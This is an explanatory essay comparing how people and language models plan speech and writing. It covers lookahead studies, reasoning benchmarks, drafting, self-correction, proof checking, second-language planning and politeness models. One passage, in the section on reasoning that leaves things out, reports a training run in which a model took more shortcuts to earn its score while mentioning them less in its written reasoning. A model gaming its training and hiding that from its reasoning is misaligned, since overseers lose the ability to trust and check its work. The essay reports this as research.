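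Here p(a, b) is how often code a occurs together with code b, and the sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The total increases with how much one code reveals about the other.

In artificial-grammar tasks, the earlier states held information mainly about the next token. In path-finding tasks, they also held information about later parts of the answer. The states kept some information about correct answers that the model didn't give, so models may keep several options available, as Claude did with *rabbit* and *habit*. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't alter any states, and they warn that their measure is useful for comparing distances within a task but doesn't measure planning directly.

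Lookahead may also change over the course of an answer. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, guess the heights of random British adults 60 times in a row. They then tried to predict later guesses from earlier internal states. The predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead, but they improved as the list grew. Late in the list, the state at a comma accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the third guess after it in one model, and almost all of it in the other.

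Yan and colleagues think this happens because a model's predictions are less certain when it continues a person's text than when it continues text that is largely its own. If so, a model plans worst at the start of an answer, where a bad choice constrains the most text. A simpler explanation is that the models always took the most probable token, which can make a list settle into a repeating pattern. Later numbers would then be easy to predict without planning, as with 0, 2, 4, 6.

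A second experiment provides some support for their view. The researchers gave the models 64 numbers drawn at random around an average and had them continue the list. When the true average was 10, the Llama model's first number averaged about −2. When the researchers instead gave it 64 of its own earlier numbers, its first number averaged about 9. The Qwen model showed no reliable improvement.

Models also differ in how many steps of a problem they can work through before answering. *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026) tested this by asking models to find a route through a network of points without writing anything down. It found that even with extra training, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o could learn to handle only four or five steps. GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples. More capable models mainly got better at handling more branches, not longer routes.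 A small model learned the task by working backwards from the goal, the method that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn in their path puzzle.

Part of this limit may come from how developers train models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that training a model to predict several tokens at once made it slightly less short-sighted. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports that training models to compute several future states before choosing a token improved their performance on puzzles such as Sudoku. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to also predict its own later states at several distances. This helped on tasks that need longer planning, although the developers had to set the distances by hand.

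### Comparing models with speakers

Some of these distances are similar to how far ahead people plan. Claude prepared *rabbit* with six words still to write before it, and a speaker who begins "The octopus below the spoon is boiling" seems to choose *boil* several words early. In both cases, an early part of the text depends on a word near the end. People who ask "Who does the artist think is chasing the ballerina?" also work out part of the later grammar before they say *who*.

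But the human and model figures measure different things. A token can be part of a word, and the human figures describe what people have ready when they start to speak, which depends on how long they have waited. The students in Ferreira and Swets's study took more than two seconds to add two numbers before saying "The answer is". A model does about as much calculation for an easy token as for a hard one, and can't delay its first token to calculate for longer. It can do more calculation only by producing more tokens, for instance in written reasoning.

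Models also differ from people in memory. A speaker has to keep a planned word in mind, but a model can leave choosing a rhyme until the end of the line and then look back at the exact word it has to rhyme with. Weak lookahead may therefore be less of a handicap for a model than for a person, at least when the information it needs is already in the text. Looking back doesn't help when the difficulty lies in something the model hasn't written yet.

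The experiments on people and on models have also used very different material. For a closer comparison, researchers could give a model a written description of a tailor and two dresses, ask it to say what is happening, and alter its internal representation of the second dress before it writes "The tailor". If this changed how the model later described the dress, and not just whether it mentioned one, the result would be comparable to Konopka's.

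Some evidence suggests that models settle the content of short answers before they begin writing them. When Maar and colleagues altered the models' state at the end of a question, the models often answered with a different noun, and the article before it changed to match. None of these experiments altered a model's plans for the second half of an opinion to see whether its first sentence would change.

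## Reasoning, drafting and revising before a model answers

A model that starts writing an opinion before it has settled the second half can still give a good answer if it reasons or writes drafts out of sight and shows only the result. This gives it some of the advantages of a person writing a letter, who can revise it before sending, but the reader has to wait and somebody has to pay for the extra computing.

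### Reasoning in writing

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They still produce one token at a time, but the first few hundred or thousand tokens aren't part of the answer. If the woman who gave the talk asks such a model for its opinion, it can write in its reasoning that the first half was clear and the second confusing before it writes the opening of its answer.

Written reasoning directly addresses the argument from commitment, because the model can write out the whole content of its answer before it starts the answer itself. It also helps with problems that take too many steps to work through internally. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, a model could write the path backwards from the goal and then copy it in the right order. Written reasoning is a weaker reply to the argument about compounding errors, because a longer text has more places to go wrong,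 so the model also has to notice some of its mistakes.

### Usually right and always right

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning helps. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times.

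The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be right every time if it tried all four questions in a group four times each. The same five models averaged only 86 per cent on this measure. For a question that a model answers correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is

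C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from c. The score for a group is the product of this figure for its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has been right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96 per cent, but its score for the group is 5/15, or 33 per cent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
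|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 tries right only 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. This compares whole answers rather than tokens, but here too, assuming independent errors makes the forecast too pessimistic.

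The questions were also unusually hard for models, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Four people answered the original question in each group, and they were right 91 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of the four missed. No one tested people on the variants or on repeated questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent.

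### What more reasoning adds

Developers often let users choose how much reasoning a model writes, and Kelly and colleagues compared the settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's faster models, scored 8 per cent on the 16-try measure with no written reasoning and 45 per cent with a lot of it. A low setting was enough for 78 per cent of that gain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent at its low setting and 68 per cent at its highest.

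The benefit of reasoning depends on the kind of question. With reasoning set to high instead of low, Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on questions about what a picture shows. Reasoning does little to correct errors in perception, such as miscounted objects, which caused about three-quarters of all the wrong answers, according to another model that classified them.

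More reasoning delays the answer. At their highest settings, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning per question and Gemini 4 Neon almost 10,000. Their developers count tokens differently, so the comparison is rough. At 40 tokens a second, 200 tokens would take five seconds and 10,000 would take more than four minutes. Some of this reasoning may be wasted, since Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at its low setting.

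A model also doesn't always use the result it has worked out. Kelly and colleagues found 132 wrong answers in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 came from the smallest models.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

A model's written reasoning can leave out something important that the model did, so reading it may not be enough to check an answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from training at Google. A penalty for shortcuts (tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

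Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less in the first run.

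This was a small run that Google didn't use for any released model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. But even before the penalty took effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. Written reasoning can therefore improve an answer without being a complete account of how the model reached it.

### Several drafts

A model can also write several complete answers, and a majority vote, another model or an automatic checker then picks one. This is a different answer to the argument from commitment, because the choice comes after the endings exist. If "The first half was very clear" leads to an awkward second sentence in one draft, another draft can be picked instead.

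It also reduces the damage from compounding errors, since one bad draft no longer spoils the result. If each draft has a chance p of being sound and the drafts fail independently, the chance that at least one of n drafts is sound is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about a 13 per cent chance of containing no errors. With ten independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains no errors rises to about 75 per cent. Ten drafts take ten times as much computing, but computers can write them at the same time, so the reader may wait only a little longer.

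But drafts by the same model don't fail independently. The third column of the table shows how well each model would do if it wrote four drafts and always chose the best one. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain 0.1 percentage points, while the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would gain 15. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the models' shortfall on the 16-try measure to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where more drafts are unlikely to help.

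A model can also choose between options partway through an answer. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of how models solve picture puzzles, describes an earlier method called Tree of Thoughts, which removes some of the limits of following a single line of reasoning by having a model explore several, evaluate them and back out of bad ones. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that generates each reasoning step by choosing the candidate with the highest confidence score. Errors can still build up if all the candidates score badly. Having the model reconsider steps that scored below 0.5 improved the results overall, though not equally on every task.

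### Checking and revising

A model can read its own draft, look for mistakes and rewrite it instead of starting again. In the two-state model of errors, this should raise the recovery rate. Writing a review and often a second answer takes time, but the larger problem is that models judge their own work poorly.

Models that review their own answers sometimes find mistakes that aren't there. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models on materials science questions without written reasoning, then had them review their answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better, so accuracy fell by 2.1 per cent overall. Of the right answers that became wrong, 70 per cent did so because the model had objected to something correct. Reviewing did the most harm on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to begin with.

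Models also overlook real mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models correct errors in their own output with how well they correct the same kind of error when someone else presents it. Most were worse at correcting their own. On the paper's measure of this blind spot, where zero means no difference, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 52.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4 per cent. Both models are now old, and current ones may score quite differently.

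Adding the word "Wait" after a model's mistake often got the model to correct it, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't start checking on their own. Models trained on few examples of people correcting themselves rarely wrote words like "Wait" after their own errors, while several models trained to reason in writing did so readily. This partly supports the LessWrong commenter who argued that models learn too little from finished human text about recovering from mistakes, and it suggests that training can help.

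Such training doesn't need a huge collection of human mistakes. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), researchers randomly corrupted parts of a model's internal state during training. To do well, the model had to detect and correct the wrong values before continuing.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises work by Li, who found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. Li's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. A strong model makes fewer careless slips, so a larger share of its errors comes from gaps or mistakes in what it learned, and rereading won't reveal those.

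*AhaPro* also points out that a model may detect a conflict in its reasoning but fail to think of a better answer, or think of one and not adopt it. Earlier work it reviews found that telling models where their errors are can help them make corrections, so finding the error is often a large part of the difficulty.

### A long proof with every step checked

An outside checker can make revision far more reliable. For example, Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. Miranda argues that the important comparison is therefore between models with and without a checker.

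Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right nine times out of ten. If a checker tests only the whole proof, the model will need about 1.4 billion attempts at the proof on average (1/0.9²⁰⁰). If the checker tests each step and the model retries it until it is right, the model will need about 222 attempts at single steps (200/0.9). This example overstates the benefit of checking, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. Still, checking each step can stop the number of attempts from growing exponentially with the proof's length.

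In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than at their sharpest. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

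According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and finished a Lean version the next day. The models had thus produced a long text one token at a time with every step correct, which is a counterexample to the claim that such texts must go wrong as they get longer.

The order of events suggests that Lean confirmed the original proof and didn't guide its writing. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate per token. The value of checking is clearer in the mathematical papers that OpenAI's models had produced earlier that month, not all of which had Lean versions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unchecked results "could have issues".

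Software can check proofs and many computer programs, but it cannot check with the same certainty whether a comment on a colleague's talk is fair.

### A separate planner

Another approach is to give the model a rough plan of what comes next. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) trained a planner to do this for GPT-2 small, an early model with 128 million parameters. They sorted the sentences of about 285,000 Wikipedia articles into types by content. Before each new sentence, the planner predicted the types of up to ten upcoming sentences, and the language model used these predictions when generating each word.

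This is aimed at commitment, since the model gets information about later sentences while writing the current one, much like a speaker with a rough plan for a talk.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. When all the guidance was the same, and so gave the model no information, perplexity was 26.67. A planner that looked one sentence ahead reduced it to 25.54, and the new planner, which drew ten possible plans of ten sentences each, reduced it to 25.32. With the new planner, the model typically gave the correct token only about 1 per cent more probability than with the one-sentence planner.

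Most of the gain from looking further ahead came within five sentences. With only one randomly drawn plan, the long-range planner did worse than the older planner, probably because the plan was often wrong. A model seems to do better when it uses several possible continuations of a text without settling on one.

Generating more plans before each sentence takes more computation, which Mai and colleagues say makes the method less practical. They mainly measured how well the model predicts existing text. Their measure of whether it writes better-organised articles showed no clear trend.

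### Revising many positions at once

Diffusion language models don't have to generate words in order. In a common design, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for each one. It keeps its most confident predictions, then uses them to predict the remaining blanks again, and repeats this until the text is complete. Some versions can also erase tokens they filled in earlier.

Such a model can fill in the end of an answer before the beginning. In the path puzzle, it could work backwards from the goal without writing any reasoning first. If it can also erase tokens, it can change an opening that no longer fits the ending. So the argument from commitment doesn't apply to this design, and erasing gives the model a way to recover from errors.

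A diffusion model can be fast because it may fill many positions in one round, but tokens chosen in the same round can clash. For example, a speaker might say "The tailor is cutting the dress" 70 per cent of the time and "The dress is being cut by the tailor" the other 30 per cent. If a model has learned these rates exactly but chooses the subject and the verb form independently in one round, it will combine *tailor* with *being cut* 21 per cent of the time and *dress* with *cutting* another 21 per cent, so 42 per cent of its sentences will start wrongly. Filling one position per round avoids this, but then the model needs as many rounds as there are tokens.

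### Reasoning while talking

Models that speak can't keep a listener waiting through a long stretch of hidden reasoning. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) calls the delay severe and adds that written reasoning, with its formulas and lists, is unsuitable for reading aloud. But forcing a model to reason in a form that is easy to listen to may make the reasoning much worse. The paper proposes letting one model reason without that constraint while a second turns the finished parts into spoken sentences.

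*Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025) uses a similar division, which it compares to the way people talk while still working out the rest of a thought. One part of the system reasons and passes its thoughts in segments to the other, which speaks. In tests, this did much better than answering without reasoning, and better than having one model switch between thinking and speaking.

A system can also talk while it reasons. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) tested models on spoken mathematics problems, and one version left the listener in silence for 12.8 seconds. The full system made short remarks about its progress, based on the reasoning it had already finished, and skipped remarks that weren't needed. This hid much of the delay, and the answers were about as accurate as when the model finished reasoning before it spoke.

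The students in Ferreira and Swets's experiment did something similar under a deadline when they said "The answer is" while still adding, but that phrase would have fitted any answer. A remark about progress gives the listener more information, but it also commits the speaker to a claim that may be wrong. If the model outputs that the first part comes to 24 and then finds a mistake, it has to correct itself openly, as a person would.

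## Which planning makes speech accurate

People who plan what they will say can catch some mistakes before they speak, as a model can in its written reasoning before it answers. But people plan the idea and the wording at different stages, and the two kinds of planning may prevent different mistakes.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Accuracy in speech can mean saying what is true, identifying the right thing for the listener, or using correct forms. "The tailor is cutting the dress" is false if he is mending it. If there are two dresses on the table, the sentence can be true and still leave the listener unsure which dress the speaker means. A learner of English who says "The tailor are cutting the dress" may be right about the event and the dress but has used the wrong verb form.

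Speakers need to plan different amounts before the first word to say something true, identify the right thing or use the correct form. To say something true, a speaker has to know the claim by the time the words commit them to it. "Yes" commits them immediately, but "The answer is" leaves every number open, so Ferreira and Swets's students could still be adding as they said it. To identify one of two dresses, the speaker has to notice the other one before finishing the phrase, and before saying *dress* if the distinguishing word is an adjective such as *long*. Speakers can usually choose the correct form without planning far ahead. When choosing between *is* and *are*, they have normally just said the subject, and to choose between *a* and *an*, they need to know only the first sound of the next word. Exceptions include questions in which English forbids *that*.

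This suggests the hypothesis that settling the content early helps accuracy more than settling the wording early. A speaker can find most words a phrase or two at a time, but a mistake in the idea carries into every later stage. If the hypothesis is right, noticing both dresses should help a speaker more than having the word *dress* ready, and outlining should help a writer more than polishing the first sentences.

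### Noticing the second cat

*Individual differences in the scope of speech planning* (Swets, Jacovina and Gerrig, 2014) gives the most direct evidence on identification. Speakers told a partner where to move a four-legged cat and then a three-legged one, a task that Swets and colleagues later repeated in three languages. The second cat was the last of three objects in a row, so speakers had to look ahead to see that "the cat" would be ambiguous. In other displays, a different object, such as a wheel, replaced the second cat, and "the cat" was enough to identify the first.

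The researchers chose speakers who differed in verbal working memory, measured with a test in which people remember words while reading sentences. Speakers with better working memory were more likely to look at the second cat before they began to talk, and to mention the difference early by saying "the four-legged cat". They took no longer to start than the other speakers, and they started sooner when there was only one cat.

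This supports the hypothesis, because the successful speakers had to see early on that there were two cats and how they differed, but they didn't need to have the second half of the sentence ready. Konopka's speakers, who noticed a second dress long before they mentioned either one, also seem to have prepared the content first.

The evidence that working memory was the cause is weaker. People with good working memory often think quickly too, and the 2014 study didn't measure speed. The link was also unreliable in the later three-language study.

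Other eye-tracking research has found that people are more likely to give a full enough description if they look at the contrasting object, especially just before they start speaking, but that they sometimes give one without looking. They may expect that a listener will need the detail. In an earlier experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, people gave more detailed descriptions of abstract figures when the listener was in the room, and started just as quickly. So how well people identify things seems to depend partly on what they are trying to do for the listener, and not only on how far ahead they can plan.

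A speaker who misses the second cat may get as far as "The cat moves below the" before noticing it and then have to go back, which usually takes a few seconds. If the speaker never notices, a partner who can see two cats can ask which one is meant. An ambiguous description is therefore often easier to correct than a false statement, which may give the listener no reason to ask. But someone reading a letter can't ask, so a writer has more reason to check for a second cat beforehand.

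### Grammar in a second language

Adults seldom make grammatical mistakes in their first language, so most research on planning and correct form is about people learning a second one. In a typical experiment, learners tell a story from a series of pictures. One group has ten minutes to prepare, while another starts immediately. Researchers score the recordings for fluency (such as syllables per minute), complexity (such as the number of clauses per sentence or the variety of words) and accuracy (such as the share of clauses without language errors). A learner who gets the story wrong can still get a perfect score for accuracy.

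*Complexity, Accuracy, and Fluency Measures in Oral Pre-Task Planning* (Suzuki, 2017) identified more than 200 relevant studies and compared 40. Earlier work generally found that preparation made learners more fluent, but the results for complexity and accuracy were mixed. In a study by Yuan and Ellis, for instance, learners who had prepared made fewer errors than those who hadn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

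Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers score accuracy. One researcher counts error-free clauses, while another checks only whether learners of Spanish use articles correctly. Preparation could improve their use of articles without reducing other errors. The instructions also vary, and some learners can prepare as they like while others are told to think about grammar. Suzuki also points out that researchers have rarely recorded what learners do with their preparation time. This makes it hard to tell whether learners benefit from working out the story or from looking for the words.

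Meta-analyses combine results from many studies by putting them on a common scale. The usual measure of the size of an effect is

d = (average score with planning − average score without planning) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is a measure of how much learners' scores vary. Johnson and Abdi Tabari reported in 2022 that planning beforehand had consistent benefits for speech in a second language. A year later they did the same for writing, where planning increased grammatical complexity by d = 0.60. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average learner who planned wrote more complex sentences than about 73 per cent of those who didn't. In an earlier synthesis, from 2017, Johnson had found an effect of 0.42 on grammatical complexity when comparing separate groups, and 0.65 on vocabulary when comparing the same learners with and without planning. He also found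 that planning improved grammatical accuracy in writing.

Effects vary widely between the studies behind these averages. Ellis and Yuan's 2004 writing experiment, with 42 learners, produced an effect of 4.42 on the variety of verb forms. Taken literally, this would put the average planner above practically everybody who hadn't planned. Johnson and colleagues found no effect on complexity in an experiment with 918 learners. The larger study deserves more weight, but the two aren't directly comparable because Ellis and Yuan counted verb forms and clauses, while Johnson and colleagues used a readability formula and the number of words before the main verb.

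Trying more complex sentences can also lead learners to make more errors. The linguist Peter Skehan attributes this to learners' limited attention. On his account, forming the message mainly affects how complex the language is, while finding words and building sentences affect how correct and fluent it is. Learners who spend ten minutes planning the plot of a story might then tell a richer story with no fewer mistakes. Peter Robinson proposes instead that people have separate pools of attention, which would allow complexity and accuracy to improve together. The mixed results fit Skehan's account a little better, but we can't decide between the two from studies that measure accuracy in different ways.

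If Skehan is right, the hypothesis fails for correct forms, and learners who want fewer errors should prepare their wording. The evidence is divided. *How do EFL learners process oral tasks with different complexity*, a study of people learning English, reports that working on form before saying something usually goes with lower accuracy, while checking the form afterwards helps a great deal. Preparing the wording may not be what lowers accuracy, because learners probably work hardest on the sentences they find most difficult, and they would make more errors in those anyway.

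Thompson (2014), in *Guided planning, task complexity and second language oral development*, got a more encouraging result by telling Japanese university students which forms to plan, such as relative clauses and the verb endings for *he* and *they*. He reports gains in accuracy as well as in fluency and complexity. Preparing the wording may therefore help when learners know which parts they are likely to get wrong.

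Preparation may also help less in conversation than in storytelling. In *Impact of task preparedness on L2 oral performance and strategy use*, Gu divided 48 Chinese learners of English into four groups for a task that involved dialogue. Those who could take their time while speaking used more complex grammar, but planning beforehand brought no comparable improvement, possibly because nobody can prepare for everything a partner might say. However, with only about a dozen learners in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

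Preparation can't supply a rule that the learner doesn't know. *Unraveling interlanguage variability* attributes the benefit of unhurried speech to the time it gives learners to retrieve the rules they have learned and check their speech against them. If a learner doesn't know that *she* takes *walks* rather than *walk*, there is no rule to retrieve, and the learner will still say "she walk" after ten minutes of planning, though perhaps with fewer pauses. This could help explain why preparation improves fluency more reliably than accuracy.

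### Outlines and polished sentences

Writing offers a better test of whether content or wording should come first, because researchers can ask people to work on one before the other. In 1988 the psychologist Ronald Kellogg had college students write short documents. Only some made an outline first. He also told some to write a rough draft without worrying about the wording and others to write polished sentences from the start.

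Judges rated documents higher when the students had outlined them. Whether students began with rough or polished sentences made no reliable difference to quality. Outlining mentally worked about as well as outlining on paper, so the benefit didn't come from having notes to look at.

Kellogg argues that planning, writing and reviewing sentences compete for the writer's attention, so a writer who has already decided what to say and in what order can give more attention to the wording. In his other experiments from this period, people who had time to plan wrote more fluently and received higher ratings for both their language and the whole text, which fits this explanation. Deciding on the content first can therefore improve the wording indirectly, at least for people who already know the language well.

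These results are the best support for the hypothesis, but they concern the quality of writing, not its truth. An outline can help a writer organise an argument well without showing that it rests on a false claim. Writers, unlike speakers, can also reread and change what they have written. The findings probably apply better to a speech or a difficult conversation that someone has time to think about than to a casual reply.

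Outlining also seems to do less for language that the writer hasn't mastered. *Effects of cognitive task complexity and online planning* describes a large experiment in which Johnson and colleagues compared different kinds of planning. Before writing an argument in English, one group of learners listed ideas, another outlined the main ideas and supporting information, a third listed what they wanted the text to achieve, and a fourth combined goals with an outline. A control group spent the time matching words. None of the kinds of planning made the learners' grammar or vocabulary more complex. Outlining may have improved their arguments, but the researchers were measuring the language.

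Planning in advance doesn't replace planning along the way. The same review discusses studies in which people who had planned beforehand also planned more while writing than people told to write continuously. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the second group was told not to worry about expression or organisation. Even so, it suggests that writers with an outline still have to make decisions about each part, much as speakers who have the outline of a message still have to fill in details.

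### When preparation makes an answer true

There is much less evidence on whether preparation makes spoken answers more likely to be true. In Ferreira and Swets's sums, one of the few relevant cases, students who finished some of the adding while talking were right as often as those who did it all beforehand. They could start early because they still knew the answer before they had to say it. A speaker has to settle the content before saying the word that states it, which may come well after the first word of the sentence.

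The sums are an unusually favourable case for planning, however, because every student knew how to add. Suppose a visitor asks three people when a museum closes on Sundays. Anna knows that it closes at five, but the weekday time comes to mind first. If she thinks for a moment before naming a time, she will probably get it right. Ben firmly believes that it closes at six. Even if he plans his whole answer in advance, he will send the visitor there too late. Ben needs to look up the time, and neither kind of planning will prompt him to do that unless he has some reason to doubt his memory. Language models have a similar limitation. Writing out more reasoning did little to correct their mistakes about what a picture shows.

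Carla has never known when the museum closes. Planning her answer can let her realise this before she starts a sentence that requires a closing time, though it can't supply the time itself. "I'm not sure, but it's probably on their website" is accurate because it expresses no more certainty than she has grounds for. The student who told his examiner that he didn't know *Othello* well enough gave the same kind of answer. Deciding on the content early matters here because "It closes at" is a poor way to begin an admission of ignorance.

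Studies of picture descriptions and second-language stories can't show whether people judge their own knowledge better when they have more time to prepare, because the pictures supply the facts. Researchers could test this by asking people factual questions aloud. One group would have ten seconds to think about their answer, and another would write down an answer at once and then have ten seconds to plan how to say it. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should give more true answers and admit ignorance more often when they don't know. The second group might sound more certain without being right more often.

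## Which planning makes speech tactful

A speaker who knows the truth may still not know how to tell it. Suppose Bob reads Ann a poem he has written and asks what she thought of it. She thought it was terrible, but she has to decide how much of that to tell him and how plainly.

### Threats to face

The best-known account of such decisions is *Politeness* (1987), by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They start from face, the image of themselves that people want others to respect. Criticism threatens face because people want approval, and requests threaten it because people want to be free to do as they like. In this account, a speaker with something threatening to say has five options:

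1. Say it bluntly ("It was terrible").
2. Say it while showing warmth ("I'm so glad you're writing, but this one didn't work for me").
3. Say it while showing reluctance to intrude ("I'm no expert, but I found it a bit weak").
4. Hint at it ("Some of the metaphors were hard to follow").
5. Keep quiet about it.

Brown and Levinson expect people to move down the list as the threat grows. They write the size of the threat as

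W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers this kind of remark. The three have no natural units, so nobody can work out W for Bob's poem, but the sum explains why Ann might be blunter with her brother than with her boss.

The five options come from a series of choices about whether to say the thing at all, whether to say it openly, and whether and how to soften it. Brown and Levinson described the logic of these choices, not their timing, but Ann can hardly word a hint before deciding to give one.

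### Being kind, honest or seen to be both

Ann wants to tell Bob the truth and also to spare his feelings. *The alignment model of indirect communication* represents this with a simple formula from earlier work on politeness. The formula scores each possible answer on how well it informs the hearer and how good it makes the hearer feel, and the speaker weighs the two scores.

Suppose Ann would give the poem 0 hearts out of 3. The numbers in the table are invented. The informing score is the natural logarithm of the probability Bob would assign to her real opinion after hearing her answer, and the feelings score is the number of hearts he would then expect her to give. Informing gets a weight of 0.45 and feelings 0.55.

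| Ann's answer | Chance Bob gives to 0 hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 40% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| "It was amazing" | 2% | 2.9 | −0.17 |

The indirect answer is narrowly the best. With just these two goals, it stays ahead only while the weight on informing is between about 0.41 and 0.48. Above that range Ann should be blunt, and below it she should lie.

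Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, proposed that speakers have a third goal, which is to appear well. If Ann can't be both honest and kind, she can at least show Bob that she cares about both. "It was terrible" makes her look unkind. After "It was amazing", Bob can't tell whether she liked the poem or was just being nice. "It wasn't amazing" is what somebody who cared about both might say. The full score for an answer w is

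U(w) = a × ln P(s | w) + b × E(hearts | w) + c × ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

Here s is the speaker's real opinion, and P(s | w) is the probability the hearer assigns to that opinion after hearing w. E(hearts | w) is the rating the hearer expects. The symbol φ is the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty, and P(φ | w) is how strongly the hearer would infer that mixture. C(w) is a small penalty for longer answers. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The formula turns scores into probabilities as a language model does for tokens, so people usually choose a high-scoring answer but not always the highest-scoring one.

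To test this, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States 12 short stories like the one about Ann and Bob. Each story gave the speaker's real opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and the speaker's aim, which was to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or both. People chose the speaker's answer from two menus, one with *It was* and *It wasn't*, the other with *terrible*, *bad*, *good* and *amazing*.

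People with both aims used *wasn't* more often for bad work than people with either aim alone. For work worth no hearts, they strongly preferred "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad". The formula with all three goals explained 97 per cent of the variation in the answers. Dropping the goal of making a good impression lowered this to 92 per cent. Other versions explained almost as much as the full one, but only the full one reproduced the preference for *wasn't* about the worst work. In a comparison that penalises extra flexibility, it beat the next best version by a factor of at least 50,000.

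For people with both aims, the estimated weights were 0.36 on informing, 0.11 on the hearer's feelings and 0.54 on appearing well. These weights aren't a direct measure of motives, because the three scores are on different scales. The larger weight on appearing well therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people care more about looking kind than about the hearer's feelings. Nobody told the participants to think about appearances, either.

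It is also doubtful whether the favourite answers were tactful, if tact has to convey what the hearer needs to know. If Ann thinks the poem is terrible, "It wasn't terrible" is untrue. Bob may guess that she is being polite and lower his estimate, but he could take her at her word. "It wasn't amazing" is true, and Bob can tell from it that she wasn't impressed.

### Deciding to soften before saying so

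In "It wasn't amazing", the softening comes in *wasn't*, before the adjective, so Ann must have decided to be indirect before she says either word. She doesn't need to have chosen the adjective by then, because *It wasn't* can lead to anything from faint praise (*bad*) to fairly clear criticism (*good*). If she has only said "It was", she can still go on to "not amazing", but after "It was terrible" it is too late to be indirect.

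This is an inference from word order. Yoon and colleagues didn't time the answers, and people picking words from menus can fill in the adjective first. The menus also left out most of what a tactful person might say. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that formulas of this kind have mainly explained choices among a few fixed options, while people speaking freely have many more strategies. Ann could praise one line of the poem, ask what Bob was trying to do in it, or offer to go through it with him. For each of these, she seems to need to decide at least as early as she does for *wasn't*.

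### What happens when planning is cut short

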